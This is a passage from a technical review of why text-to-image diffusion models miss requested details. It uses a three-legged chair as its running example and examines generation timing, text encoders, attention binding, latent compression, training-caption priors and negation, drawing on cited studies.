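That conclusion is sound for plausible texture but less so for requested details. The similarity score compares the general content of two pictures, so it could stay close to 1 even if the piping disappeared from a cushion. Most prompts in the main set also had only one attribute to get right. The result held less well for some models. In PixArt-Alpha, an early diffusion transformer, dropping the prompt for the last 30 of 50 steps cut the similarity to 0.744 and made the pictures match their captions much less closely. A different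 sampling method reduced the damage.

### What newer models do

Many newer diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use a simpler mixture of $(1-t)$ parts image and $t$ parts noise. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}(f,t) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^{2}\cdot\frac{P(f)}{N}$$

and the same order follows. With evenly spaced steps, the coarse pattern from the earlier example emerges 9 per cent of the way through and the fine one halfway.

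Measurements fit fairly well with the idea that models settle the overall layout early. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, scored how well each model's running estimate of the finished picture matched the prompt. The score rose steeply, then levelled off after about 11 per cent of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent in FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates showed the main layout. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) looked inside the networks of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and found that layout and large outlines were stable after 20 to 30 per cent of the process.

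Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026), in *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*, tracked each frequency separately. If $X_0(f)$ is the part of the final image at frequency $f$ and $X^{\text{pred}}(f,t)$ is the same part of the model's estimate at time $t$, their measure of progress is

$$\gamma(f,t) = 1 - \frac{|X_0(f) - X^{\text{pred}}(f,t)|^2}{|X_0(f)|^2}$$

The measure reaches 1 when that part of the picture has its final form. Low frequencies reached 1 early, and the highest only at the very end. The researchers then built a sampler that adds random noise during generation and directs most of it to the frequencies still unfinished. In FLUX.2 [klein], this raised a score for human preference from 0.984 to 1.005 over the default sampler, while a score for how well the pictures matched the prompt stayed at 0.735. In FLUX.1-dev, both scores rose slightly. On these measures, better handling of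 fine patterns made the pictures a little more attractive but did little for prompt adherence.

The strongest evidence on when the prompt influences the picture comes from *DifFRACT*, in which Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced the influence of text through FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast model that needs only four steps. They split the network's activity into recognisable features, such as one for a cat's eyes, and calculated how much of each feature's input came from the text side of the network. This share averaged 89.9 per cent in the first step and 5.4 per cent in the fourth. When they suppressed the text features for "cat" in the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2 per cent of the pictures. Suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

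Other models make the change less completely. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text share fell from about 92 per cent to 36 per cent by the end. The prompt therefore still has a fair amount of influence late on in that model, and the details don't come from the image alone.

The starting noise also influences the early steps, because it has coarse patterns that affect where things go. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) kept the starting noise fixed and requested between 1 and 50 animals of 30 kinds. Across 3,000 images, the animals tended to appear in the same places whatever the prompt asked for. In *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024), small changes to the starting noise, mainly at low frequencies, were enough to replace guidance in Stable Diffusion 2.1. A designer's prompt may largely determine that the picture shows a chair, while the seed strongly affects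 where the chair stands and which way it faces.

### Two meanings of "detail"

Signal processing uses "detail" to mean a fine pattern, but in a design brief a detail is any requirement that someone might check, whatever its size. For example, the number of legs on a chair is a detail to the workshop, even though the legs are among the largest shapes in the picture.

Suppose the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and the chair takes up half of that. Under the power law with $\alpha = 2$, three of its features compare roughly as follows:

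| Feature | Size in the picture | Cycles per image | Power relative to the legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 250 pixels apart | 4 | 1 |
| Slats | 50 pixels apart | 20 | 1/25 |
| White piping | A stripe 5 pixels wide | 100 | 1/625 |

These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because a chair is not a repeating wave and any sharp edge contains many frequencies. They still show how far apart the requirements are.

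The piping fits the coarse-to-fine explanation well because it is a fine pattern that emerges late, when the network relies mainly on the surrounding picture, and a plain seam is a plausible edge for a cushion. Compression is a separate cause of the same failure. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how compressing images into latents smooths fine texture and produces faults in small text and regular patterns. A 5-pixel stripe is narrower than the 8-pixel blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Models that remove noise from the pixels directly avoid this loss, but with ordinary noise they still produce the piping last.

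The carved "No. 7" only partly fits this explanation, which accounts for a garbled 7, because the strokes are fine patterns, but not for a blank top rail. *TextGuider* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed attempts by FLUX to draw requested lettering. In the successful attempts, attention to the quoted words settled on the right area during the early steps, while in the failures it was weak or drifted to other objects. Adjusting the latent to correct this during the first 25 of 100 steps made more of the requested words appear. The model seems to reserve a place for the lettering early and form the letters later, and either stage can go wrong.

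Timing alone does not explain why the chair has four legs when the designer asked for three. Legs are large and take shape in the first steps, when the prompt has the most influence. In a demonstration with Stable Diffusion 3.5, *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) improved prompt adherence by adjusting the early steps, and the same adjustment did much less in the middle or at the end. If timing were all that mattered, the number of legs would be one of the most reliable things in the picture. The same goes for the second armrest. Timing can explain why a fourth leg stays once it has formed, because later steps give it grain and a foot instead of removing it. But the leg must have appeared for another reason, perhaps because of how the network handles the word "three" or how many four-legged chairs were in its training data.

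### Counts are neither coarse nor fine

The word "three" reaches the network early enough to influence how many objects appear. *CountSteer* (2025) observed that in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the number and arrangement of objects begin to emerge within the first few steps. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) timed the effect of number words in three newer models and found that these words also act in the first steps.

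Yue and Vance studied five open models by changing only the number in the prompt and keeping the object and starting noise fixed. People who didn't know what the prompt had asked for counted the objects in 3,088 of the images. For requests of two to eight objects, when the counts in a pair of images differed, the larger request produced the larger count 80 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Changing a small number in the prompt therefore tends to move the count in the right direction, though the count may still be wrong.

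As the requested number of objects rose past ten, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev soon stopped following it, while FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image followed it loosely up to twenty-five. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" in the prompt kept the composition and changed the count, but the count fell as often as it rose.

To find out what set the count, Yue and Vance split the starting noise into coarse and fine parts, kept the coarse part (up to eight cycles per image) and redrew the fine part. The layout survived about as well as it did when they changed the number in the prompt, yet the count of a large group moved about two thirds as far. A large group can therefore keep its arrangement while fine noise changes how many objects are in it. They also supplied the number as a layout, by starting from a noisy grid containing the right number of objects.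 The model then drew the requested count in 59 per cent of images, compared with 4 per cent from the prompt alone.

The chair's five slats fall between these cases. Five is within the range where number words work, but the slats repeat at 20 cycles per image, a finer scale than the noise that fixed the layout in this experiment. Yue and Vance tested separate objects such as desks and coils, and parts of a single object may behave differently. A chair back with twenty thin spindles would probably be much harder than one with five slats, because of both the number and the spacing.

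### Models that do not use diffusion

The derivation applies only to models that generate images by removing noise, and the experiment by Falck and colleagues shows that even in those models, the order in which features appear depends on the kind of noise. An autoregressive model has no noise schedule. It produces a picture piece by piece, in an order its designers choose. If it worked in rows from the top, it would finish the carving on the top rail before it started the legs, so the large features at the bottom of the picture would come last.

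When a closed product leaves out the piping, the coarse-to-fine order may have nothing to do with it. Compression is an explanation that applies to more kinds of model. Yan and colleagues describe the same kind of loss when a system converts an image into entries from a fixed codebook, and autoregressive models often use such codes. That conversion can remove a thin white stripe regardless of the order in which the model generates the image.

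## Where do words lose their effect inside the model?

Timing can't explain the fourth leg, so the word "three" may have already lost its effect before the legs formed. The model can lose a requirement in the text encoder, in the attention layers that combine the words with the image, or in the compression of the image.

Some studies only record what happens inside a model when a picture goes wrong, which shows a correlation. Others change something inside the model and check whether the picture changes, which is better evidence of a cause. Both need access to the model's internal vectors, so researchers ran all the experiments below on open models or their own small models.

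### The text encoder

A long brief can lose requirements before Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts drawing. The model's text encoder, CLIP, takes 77 tokens, two of which mark the start and end of the prompt, according to *STEDiff* (2026). That leaves 75 tokens for text, and the standard software cuts off the rest. The chair brief fits easily, but the 160-word bedroom prompt from Wen and colleagues' study would have lost more than half its words. *Long-CLIP* (2024) raised the limit to 248 tokens with an encoder that can replace the original in an image generator.

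CLIP also has trouble with the relations between words. It is trained to match images with whole captions, using only the vector for each caption's end marker. *Magnet* (2024) points out that this training doesn't check the vectors of individual words. CLIP can usually pick the right caption for a photograph from a batch of unrelated ones by knowing which things are mentioned, so word order rarely matters in training. But only word order distinguishes "a blue cushion with white piping" from "a white cushion with blue piping".

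*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) summarises tests of this weakness. One test, Winoground, uses pairs of images whose captions have the same words in a different order. CLIP-style models matched the images to their captions only slightly better than chance. Other tests found problems with spatial relations, negation and counting, which all matter for a specification such as a chair with three legs and an armrest "on the left only".

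Those tests involve matching rather than drawing, so they are only indirect evidence about why a cushion comes out the wrong colour. A case study in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) gives more direct evidence. It compared an apple generated from the prompt "a red apple" with one generated from the vectors for the same words taken from "a green bag and a red apple". The second apple had large green patches. CLIP processes text from left to right, so "green" had already altered the vector for "red". The case study is an intervention, but it covers only one example.

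Developers responded with bigger encoders. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from CLIP, with about 124 million parameters, to the language model T5, with about 11 billion. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two versions of CLIP, and FLUX.2 uses general-purpose language models such as Mistral and Qwen. The usual assumption was that a richer representation of the prompt would produce a more faithful image.

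Spingarn and colleagues tested whether image models use that richer information. For each word in a prompt, they collected unrelated sentences with the same word in the same position, ran them through the encoder and averaged the word's vectors. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but contains nothing about the words around it in the prompt. They gave these averages to unmodified versions of Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 [schnell] and FLUX.2 [klein].

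Pictures made from the averaged vectors were often about as good as those made from the full vectors. An AI judge that didn't know which was which rated the averaged-vector pictures no worse at least 65 per cent of the time for most models and sets of prompts. It rated the full-vector pictures no worse 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In the same test on older models, the figure for averaged vectors was 4 per cent for SDXL and 0.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The older models apparently rely on the encoder to work out how the words relate, while the newer transformers can do much of this themselves from the words and their order.

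Lettering was the main exception. On prompts that asked for written text, the averaged vectors did at least as well in only 24 to 37 per cent of comparisons. A word in quotation marks gets a different vector from the same word without them, and averaging removes the difference. The carved "No. 7" may therefore depend on the encoder more than the blue cushion does. Averaging also worsened results on long, detailed prompts, where the figure was 42 to 57 per cent.

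Spatial relations can be fragile even with a modern encoder. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in one of eight arrangements. With T5 as the encoder, information about the relation was mostly in the vector for the second shape rather than in the vectors for words such as "above" or "left of". When they subtracted "lower left" from the second shape's vector and added "lower right", the shapes moved accordingly.

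Because that one vector held so much of the information, rewording a prompt could lower accuracy even when the meaning stayed the same. Adding "the" before the second shape cut the accuracy of the arrangement from 81 to 50 per cent. In a version of the model that replaced T5 with fixed random vectors and position markers, accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent. That version developed a separate attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) for relation words. Disabling that head cut accuracy on relations from 67 to 33 per cent.

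Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoder could be the bottleneck for spatial relations in real systems. Spingarn and colleagues' results count against this for the newer transformers, which performed fairly well without the context that T5 supplies. The results probably differ because the small models were trained on only a few sentence patterns, whereas released models were trained on widely varied captions. Both studies changed the text vectors or the network and observed the effect, so the evidence is causal, but the sensitivity to the word "the" was observed in pictures of circles and squares.

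### Missing objects and misplaced colours

Attention has to connect the words with the right parts of the picture. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) described two ways this failed in Stable Diffusion. In "catastrophic neglect", an object in the prompt doesn't appear at all. In incorrect attribute binding, a property attaches to the wrong object or to none. The paper's remedy strengthens attention to the neglected object while the picture forms. According to the paper, this should also help with colours, since an object has to appear in the picture before it can have the right colour.

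Attention can also fall on the wrong part of the image. In an example from the 2022 study of structured guidance, the attention for "bird" fell on a bear's mouth, and the model drew the bear with something like a beak. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023) addressed such errors by aligning the attention maps of words that belong together, such as a colour and its noun. In the paper's examples from a competing method, pink spread to a wall in one picture and a chair in another. Changing the attention improved the pictures in these studies, which is evidence that attention contributed to the errors in Stable Diffusion.

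Newer open models still leave things out, especially when a prompt asks for many. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, gave FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium simple prompts with two to six objects. The last column below is a calculation of how often FLUX would succeed if each object had the same chance of appearing however many others the prompt contained:

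| Objects requested | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX if objects did not interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| 3 | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| 4 | 44% | 59% | 66% |
| 5 | 29% | 38% | 59% |
| 6 | 18% | 24% | 53% |

A success rate of 81 per cent for two objects implies about 90 per cent for each. At that rate, all six objects should appear in just over half of the pictures, but they appeared together in fewer than one in five. Longer lists therefore seem to make each object less likely to appear. These figures may not apply directly to the chair, because its eight requirements are mostly parts and properties of one object.

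Baek and colleagues then looked for signs of the omission inside FLUX. While the picture formed, they recorded the key of each object's word, the vector that attention matches against locations in the image. Using keys from the best attention head, a simple classifier predicted with 91 per cent accuracy whether the object would be missing from the final picture. At the start of every run, the keys indicated that the objects were missing, because nothing had formed yet. Each key changed as its object appeared, and stayed closer to its starting state if the object didn't appear.

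This much is correlational, but the researchers went on to change the keys. They calculated the average difference between the keys of missing and present objects and scaled it to length one, which gives a direction $\theta$. During the first half of generation they pushed the key $k$ of each object's word along it:

$$k \leftarrow k + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much the keys normally vary in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Pushing towards "missing" raised the success rate for six objects in FLUX from 18 to 40 per cent, presumably because it keeps the image using the word for longer. Pushing the other way cut the rate to 2 per cent. Pushing in a random direction also raised it, to 30 per cent, so part of the gain may come simply from disturbing the model.

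In a further test on 100 pictures with a missing object, applying the change to that object's word made it appear in 70 of them. Applying it to the words for objects already in the picture brought the missing one back in only 14. The change also helped with neglected shapes and textures, but it sometimes produced extra copies of an object, which is a problem when a design specifies an exact number, such as a chair with five slats.

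Binding has improved more clearly. In *Prompt Reinjection*'s baseline scores, FLUX.1-dev drew a single object in the requested colour 77 per cent of the time. If two objects did not interfere, both should be right about 59 per cent of the time (0.77 × 0.77), but the actual figure was 46 per cent. Some of this gap is due to missing objects rather than swapped colours. For Qwen-Image, the same calculation gives 80 per cent and the actual figure was 77, so there was little interference.

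*TexTailor* (2026) shows an example where Qwen-Image still fails on the prompt "A blue cloud and a white sky". Changing the text guidance during generation fixed the error. Clouds are usually white and skies blue, so the model's learned associations may also have contributed. One picture isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the text guidance.

### Does more attention mean more influence?

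The attention a word receives may not show how much it matters, despite what the early remedies suggest. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested this in Stable Diffusion 3. At each step, they blocked the token that received the most attention in each head, in either one or three layers. Over 553 prompts, the average match between picture and prompt didn't fall, although the pictures changed about six times as much as when they blocked random tokens.

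A map in which "armrest" gets little attention is therefore weak evidence that the model neglected the armrest. However, the measure of prompt adherence was itself based on CLIP and might not have detected a missing slat.

In Qwen-Image, much of the attention goes to tokens that the user never typed. Its encoder is a chat model, so the system wraps each prompt in the fixed tokens that mark a chat message, and five of these stay in the sequence after the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that these five tokens received 76 per cent of the attention from the image to the text on short prompts, and 29 per cent on prompts about ten times as long.

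The markers start with almost no information about the prompt. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average taken from other prompts, the pictures mostly stayed the same. To find out what the markers do later, they generated an apple and a banana in parallel runs and copied attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. Starting with the heads that attended most to the prompt's words did not produce a banana. When they started with the heads that attended least to those words, copying 18 per cent of the heads was enough.

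They then blocked particular routes between tokens. Stopping the markers from taking information from the prompt's words made little difference, but stopping them from taking it from the image erased the apple within two layers. The information seems to pass from the prompt into the image in the first layer and from the image to the markers in the second. Later layers can then use the markers to preserve the object's identity as an apple. This is strong causal evidence for how the model carries an object's identity, but the experiments used a fast version of the model, a single denoising step and very simple prompts. They also didn't test whether words like "three" or "left" take the same route.

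### Prompt forgetting

In transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text vectors change at every layer, and training does little to protect them because it scores only the image. *Prompt Reinjection* sets this out by following the training signal back through the network. If $T^{(l)}$ stands for the text vectors after layer $l$, $I^{(L)}$ for the image vectors after the last layer and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error, then

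$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial T^{(l)}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I^{(L)}}\cdot\frac{\partial I^{(L)}}{\partial T^{(l)}}$$

The last factor is how much the final image vectors would change if the text vectors at layer $l$ changed. If the vectors for "left" and "right" differ but the later layers don't use the difference, the factor is zero for that difference, so training does nothing to preserve it. *Prompt Reinjection* suggests that future models could also learn to reconstruct the prompt from the text vectors, in which case training would favor preserving such differences.

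To see how much information survives, the researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, for each layer of Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Each probe used only a token's vector to classify the token as a noun, an adjective, a number, a spatial word or something else. The probes' accuracy fell with depth in all three models, most steeply for spatial words. The models also scored worst on prompts about position.

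The probes have two weaknesses. They test only whether a vector still belongs to a spatial word, not whether the word was "left" or "right". A failed probe also doesn't prove the information is gone, because it may have moved to other tokens or taken a form the probe can't read. The paper acknowledges this second weakness and reports a check with stronger probes. In the deepest layer tested, near the end of generation, a simple probe was right 88 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent at the start of the network. A stronger probe that could use the whole sequence reached 92 per cent, so some of the apparent loss was only a change of form.

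The repair puts the earlier information back. The researchers take the text vectors from an early layer, usually the first or second, and add a small amount of them to every later layer:

$$T_{\text{new}} = \hat{T}^{(l)} + w\,\hat{T}^{(\text{early})}R$$

The hats mean that both sets of vectors have been put on the same scale. $R$ is a rotation that lines up the early vectors with the later ones, and $w$ is only 0.025. Nobody has to retrain the model. On GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts, the results were as follows:

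| Model | Overall | Position | Counting | Two coloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 67.9 → 70.6 | 21.5 → 25.0 | 60.3 → 63.8 | 55.0 → 55.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 71.8 → 76.4 | 25.8 → 32.0 | 70.6 → 73.4 | 59.5 → 66.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66.1 → 69.9 | 19.5 → 25.3 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 45.8 → 52.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.6 → 89.3 | 75.5 → 80.3 | 90.6 → 91.6 | 76.8 → 78.5 |

The repair raised the overall score by 4.65 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 3.73 points for FLUX, which the paper reports as relative gains of 6.48 and 5.64 per cent. Stable Diffusion 3.5 still got about two thirds of the position prompts wrong. Counting improved only a little in all four models, so forgetting is probably not the main reason for the chair's fourth leg.

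Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the layer and the weight using GenEval itself. Without the repair, Stable Diffusion 3 also scored higher at a slightly lower guidance scale, so the repair's advantage shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.5 when each version uses its best setting. But HunyuanImage-2.1 rose from 77.1 to 83.1 without an extensive search for good settings, and its counting score rose from 59 to 74. Scores on two other benchmarks also improved.

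The repair shows that more information from the prompt in the deeper layers helps. It doesn't prove that forgetting caused the original mistakes, since a stronger text signal might also compensate for some other fault. The findings on Qwen-Image are another reason for caution. If the word "apple" has already had its effect in the first layer, it doesn't matter much that its vector fades by the thirtieth. For the last 80 per cent of the steps, Li and colleagues disabled the quarter of attention heads that drew most on the prompt's words, and the GenEval score fell by only 1.4 points.

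The two sets of results are compatible if how long the model needs the original words depends on the kind of information. An object's identity can remain in the image and in the chat markers, while the model may need the original words for longer to represent a relation such as "on the left only". The larger gains for position fit this explanation, but testing it would require an experiment like the one with the banana.

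### Prompts in an unfamiliar format

The layout of a prompt can also affect how much the prompt influences the image. Many developers now train models on long captions with fixed headings. In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on 100 million images with captions divided into a summary, setting, subject, style and mood. The heading marks and line breaks in these captions received more than 20 times as much attention as the average token, although they don't describe the picture.

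With ordinary prompts that lacked the headings, attention from the image to the text was much weaker in the early steps, and the pictures were also worse. On a benchmark of detailed prompts, the standard model scored 78.6 out of 100 with the full structured captions but 55.5 with the benchmark's original wording, even though that wording contains the details the benchmark checks.

Shuffling the headings lowered the score to 77.1, and removing them while keeping the text lowered it to 77.2, so the headings account for little of the drop. Most of the drop appears only when the long description is also removed, which suggests that the model had come to depend on captions of a familiar length and style.

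Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale down the output of attention. In their version,

$$G = \mathrm{sigmoid}(C + B(t))$$

$C$ depends on the content of each token, and $B(t)$ depends only on the denoising step. An ordinary gate, which has only $C$, reduced attention to the heading marks the most and raised the score on original prompts to 59.0. Adding $B(t)$ raised it to 60.7, and the image drew more on the text in the early steps. Reducing attention to meaningless tokens was therefore not enough by itself, which agrees with Wu and Summa's finding that a model can lose the tokens it attends to most without much harm.

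To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers reversed the order of $B(t)$ in the trained model and changed nothing else, which lowered the score by 2.6 points. Using the average of $B(t)$ at every step had no clear effect, so the timing seems to matter, but not hugely. The attention measurements are correlational, while the prompt and gate changes are interventions. The models had about 1.25 billion parameters and made images only 320 pixels wide, far smaller than current products.

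A plain sentence about the chair might therefore work less well than the same requirements written in the style of the training captions. Companies rarely publish that style, so a designer who copied the headings from *TSGate* into a closed product would be guessing.

### Small parts and compression

The chair's finest details can also be lost when the image is decoded from the latent. The latent represents each block of eight by eight pixels, which holds 192 numbers, with only four numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. The decoder fills in the rest from what it learned about images in training. This works well for wood grain, where many patterns are equally acceptable. Lettering has only one correct arrangement of strokes, so plausible but wrong detail can turn a 7 into a 1 or into a shape that isn't a character.

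Suppose the carved figure fills two blocks, making it 8 pixels wide and 16 high. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has eight numbers to describe the figure's shape, the colour of the wood and the shadows in the carving, while FLUX.1 has 32. In a close-up that makes the figure four times as wide and high, both models have 16 times as many numbers for it. The same carving can therefore be illegible in a picture of the whole chair but sharp in a picture of the top rail.

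Newer transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 add a second grouping, combining four neighbouring blocks into one image token that covers 16 by 16 pixels. White piping 5 pixels wide shares its token with the blue fabric beside it. Each attention head gives both the same mix of words, and the network has to encode which part is blue and which is white in a single vector. Compression can therefore make binding errors more likely as well as blur edges.

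With an open model, users can easily test compression on its own by encoding a photograph of a real carved chair and decoding it straight away, without a prompt or added noise. If the carving comes back garbled, compression is the cause. If it comes back intact, the latent can hold the carving, and the fault in a generated picture lies in an earlier stage. Users of closed products can't run this test because they have no access to the encoder.

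The legs are too large for compression to affect them much. A leg 30 pixels wide and 400 high covers nearly 200 blocks, so compression might blur its brass foot but would not add a fourth leg to the chair.

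## Why do generators draw the usual version of a thing instead of the requested one?

When a generator is asked for a three-legged chair and draws one with four legs, the cause may be its training data, in which nearly every chair has four legs. Compression can't add a leg to a chair, and the word "three" reaches the network early enough to influence the count.

A diffusion model learns to produce pictures in roughly the proportions in which they accompany a given caption. Bayes' rule shows how much a request has to overcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set holds a million pictures of chairs, of which 990,000 have four legs and 10,000 have three. People seldom write about chair legs, so "three legs" appears in the captions of only 2 per cent of the three-legged chairs. It also appears by mistake with 0.1 per cent of the four-legged ones, perhaps because one leg is out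 of sight. Then

$$P(3 \mid \text{"three legs"}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.01}{0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 0.17$$

The phrase is 20 times as likely to appear with a three-legged chair as with a four-legged one, but four-legged chairs are 99 times as common. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would therefore draw three legs in about one picture in six when given the phrase.

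Guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt, should help. In theory, a guidance scale of $w$ raises the factor of 20 to the power $w$, so at $w = 2$ the odds of three legs become 400 to 99, a probability of about 80 per cent. At $w = 7.5$, three legs would be almost certain. Models still miscount at these settings, possibly because the network has learned a much weaker link between words and legs than the captions support. If the learned factor is 1.2 instead of 20, even a scale of 7.5 gives three legs a probability of less than 4 per cent.

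Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training proportions in *Moving Alphabet* by training video models from scratch on coloured letters drifting across a black background. A model trained only on scenes with three letters got the colours right 89 per cent of the time for three letters, but 38 per cent for one. When a sixth of the training scenes had one letter, colour accuracy for one letter rose to 94 per cent. Moderate rarity therefore did little harm in this simple setting. In real training data, three-legged chairs may be much rarer than one in six, and their captions may not mention the legs.

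### What captions leave out

Captions from the web are a poor source for such details. *Paper Summary #12* (2024), a blog post on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, says they typically omit the position, number, colour and size of objects, and any text in the picture. A model can't learn what "three legs" looks like from a photo of a three-legged chair captioned "my new chair".

Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that image models missed words in long prompts because the captions they were trained on were inaccurate. They trained a separate model to describe pictures and used it to relabel the training set. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first compared three experimental models, trained on human captions, short generated captions and detailed generated captions. The resulting 2023 paper, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, reports that training on highly descriptive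 captions made models follow prompts substantially better.

A more recent example is *Lens* (2026), which includes the instructions for captioning its 800-million-image training set. Captioners are told to include colours, textures, relationships between objects, any visible text and "possibly the count number of each object type". A captioner could follow these instructions and write "one oak chair" without mentioning the legs, because a leg is part of an object rather than a separate object.

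*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared five captioning models and found that the choice substantially affected the image generator trained on their captions. Caption length also mattered. A generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17 out of 1 on GenEval's short prompts, while one trained only on short captions scored 0.47. Repeating each prompt twelve times raised the long-caption generator's score to 0.49, although repetition adds no information. When a language model expanded the prompts, the long-caption generator scored 0.73 and the short-caption generator 0.60. The generator therefore learned more from long captions, but it needed long prompts to use what it had learned.

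Generated captions can also be wrong. The table continues the invented example, assuming that better captions mention the legs of 80 per cent of the three-legged chairs:

| Captions | Three-legged chairs labelled "three legs" | Four-legged chairs labelled "three legs" | Chance of three legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 200 | 990 | 17% |
| Detailed, 0.1% errors | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| Detailed, 1% errors | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |

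Four-legged chairs are so common that mislabelling even a small share of them does a lot of damage. Zheng and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they deliberately corrupted captions. When the captions mentioned every attribute but got half of the values wrong, colour accuracy fell from 95 to 21 per cent. For the same amount of corruption, wrong statements did more harm than missing ones to all four attributes they measured. A captioner would introduce this kind of error if it counted only the visible legs of a chair whose fourth leg is hidden behind the seat.

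### Requests that contradict common sense

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested 14 models on 1,092 scenarios from school subjects such as physics and biology. Each scenario has three prompts. The first describes the ordinary world. The second changes a rule and describes the visible result, and the third changes the rule but leaves the model to work out the result. Every model scored lower on the changed worlds, as these scores from one of the two AI judges show:

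| Model | Ordinary | Changed, result described | Changed, result left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The scoring rule exaggerates the drop somewhat. If a model scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, it received zero for the other two versions, which penalises weaker models most.

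Lei and colleagues then looked for the cause in ten open models. They compared pairs of things that rarely occur together with common pairs. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.99 on common pairs and 0.90 on rare ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.97 and 0.86, so unfamiliarity alone lowered their scores by about a tenth. Replacing the names of objects with descriptions, to weaken the usual associations, raised scores on the changed worlds by only 0.01 to 0.09. In a test with simple symbols and rules such as gravity that pulls sideways, Qwen-Image scored 0.40 whether the rule was normal or altered, so it seems to have trouble applying any rule.

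A three-legged chair is more like a rare pair than like a world with sideways gravity, which suggests that being unusual makes it only modestly harder to draw. Counts may behave differently. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes using Gemini to edit pictures of animals so that each had an exact number of legs. The failures were consistent with a bias towards familiar bodies, but the rejected pictures also included ambiguous and poor-quality ones.

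### "No armrest on the right"

The designer could also specify the single armrest by writing "no second armrest". That is risky, because captions mostly describe what a picture contains. *Lens* instructs its captioner not to write phrases like "no visible text". Training on such captions gives a model few examples where an object is named in the caption but absent from the picture.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The cup had to appear in both cases, so a model couldn't pass by drawing nothing. Across eleven open model configurations, accuracy on colour fell from 85.0 per cent for the positive prompts to 31.3 per cent for the negated ones. The drop was 14.6 points for directions such as "left of", and under 3 points for "near" and "far from". Counting positive and negated statements together,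 41.5 per cent of failures were cases where the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

The benchmark uses ten colours, so if a model dropped "non-red" from the prompt and drew cups in all ten equally often, nine cups in ten would pass. The score of 31 per cent for colour suggests that naming a colour makes it more likely to appear, even after "non". Elfatairy and colleagues point out that a control prompt with no colour in it would separate the two effects, but they leave that test for later work.

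Closed models have the same weakness. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used prompts such as "a desk without a lamp". Human raters saw the unwanted thing in 87.3 per cent of the pictures from two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. To compare more models, the researchers used an automatic score of how much more strongly the thing appears under the positive prompt than under the negated one. A perfect model would score 1. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027.

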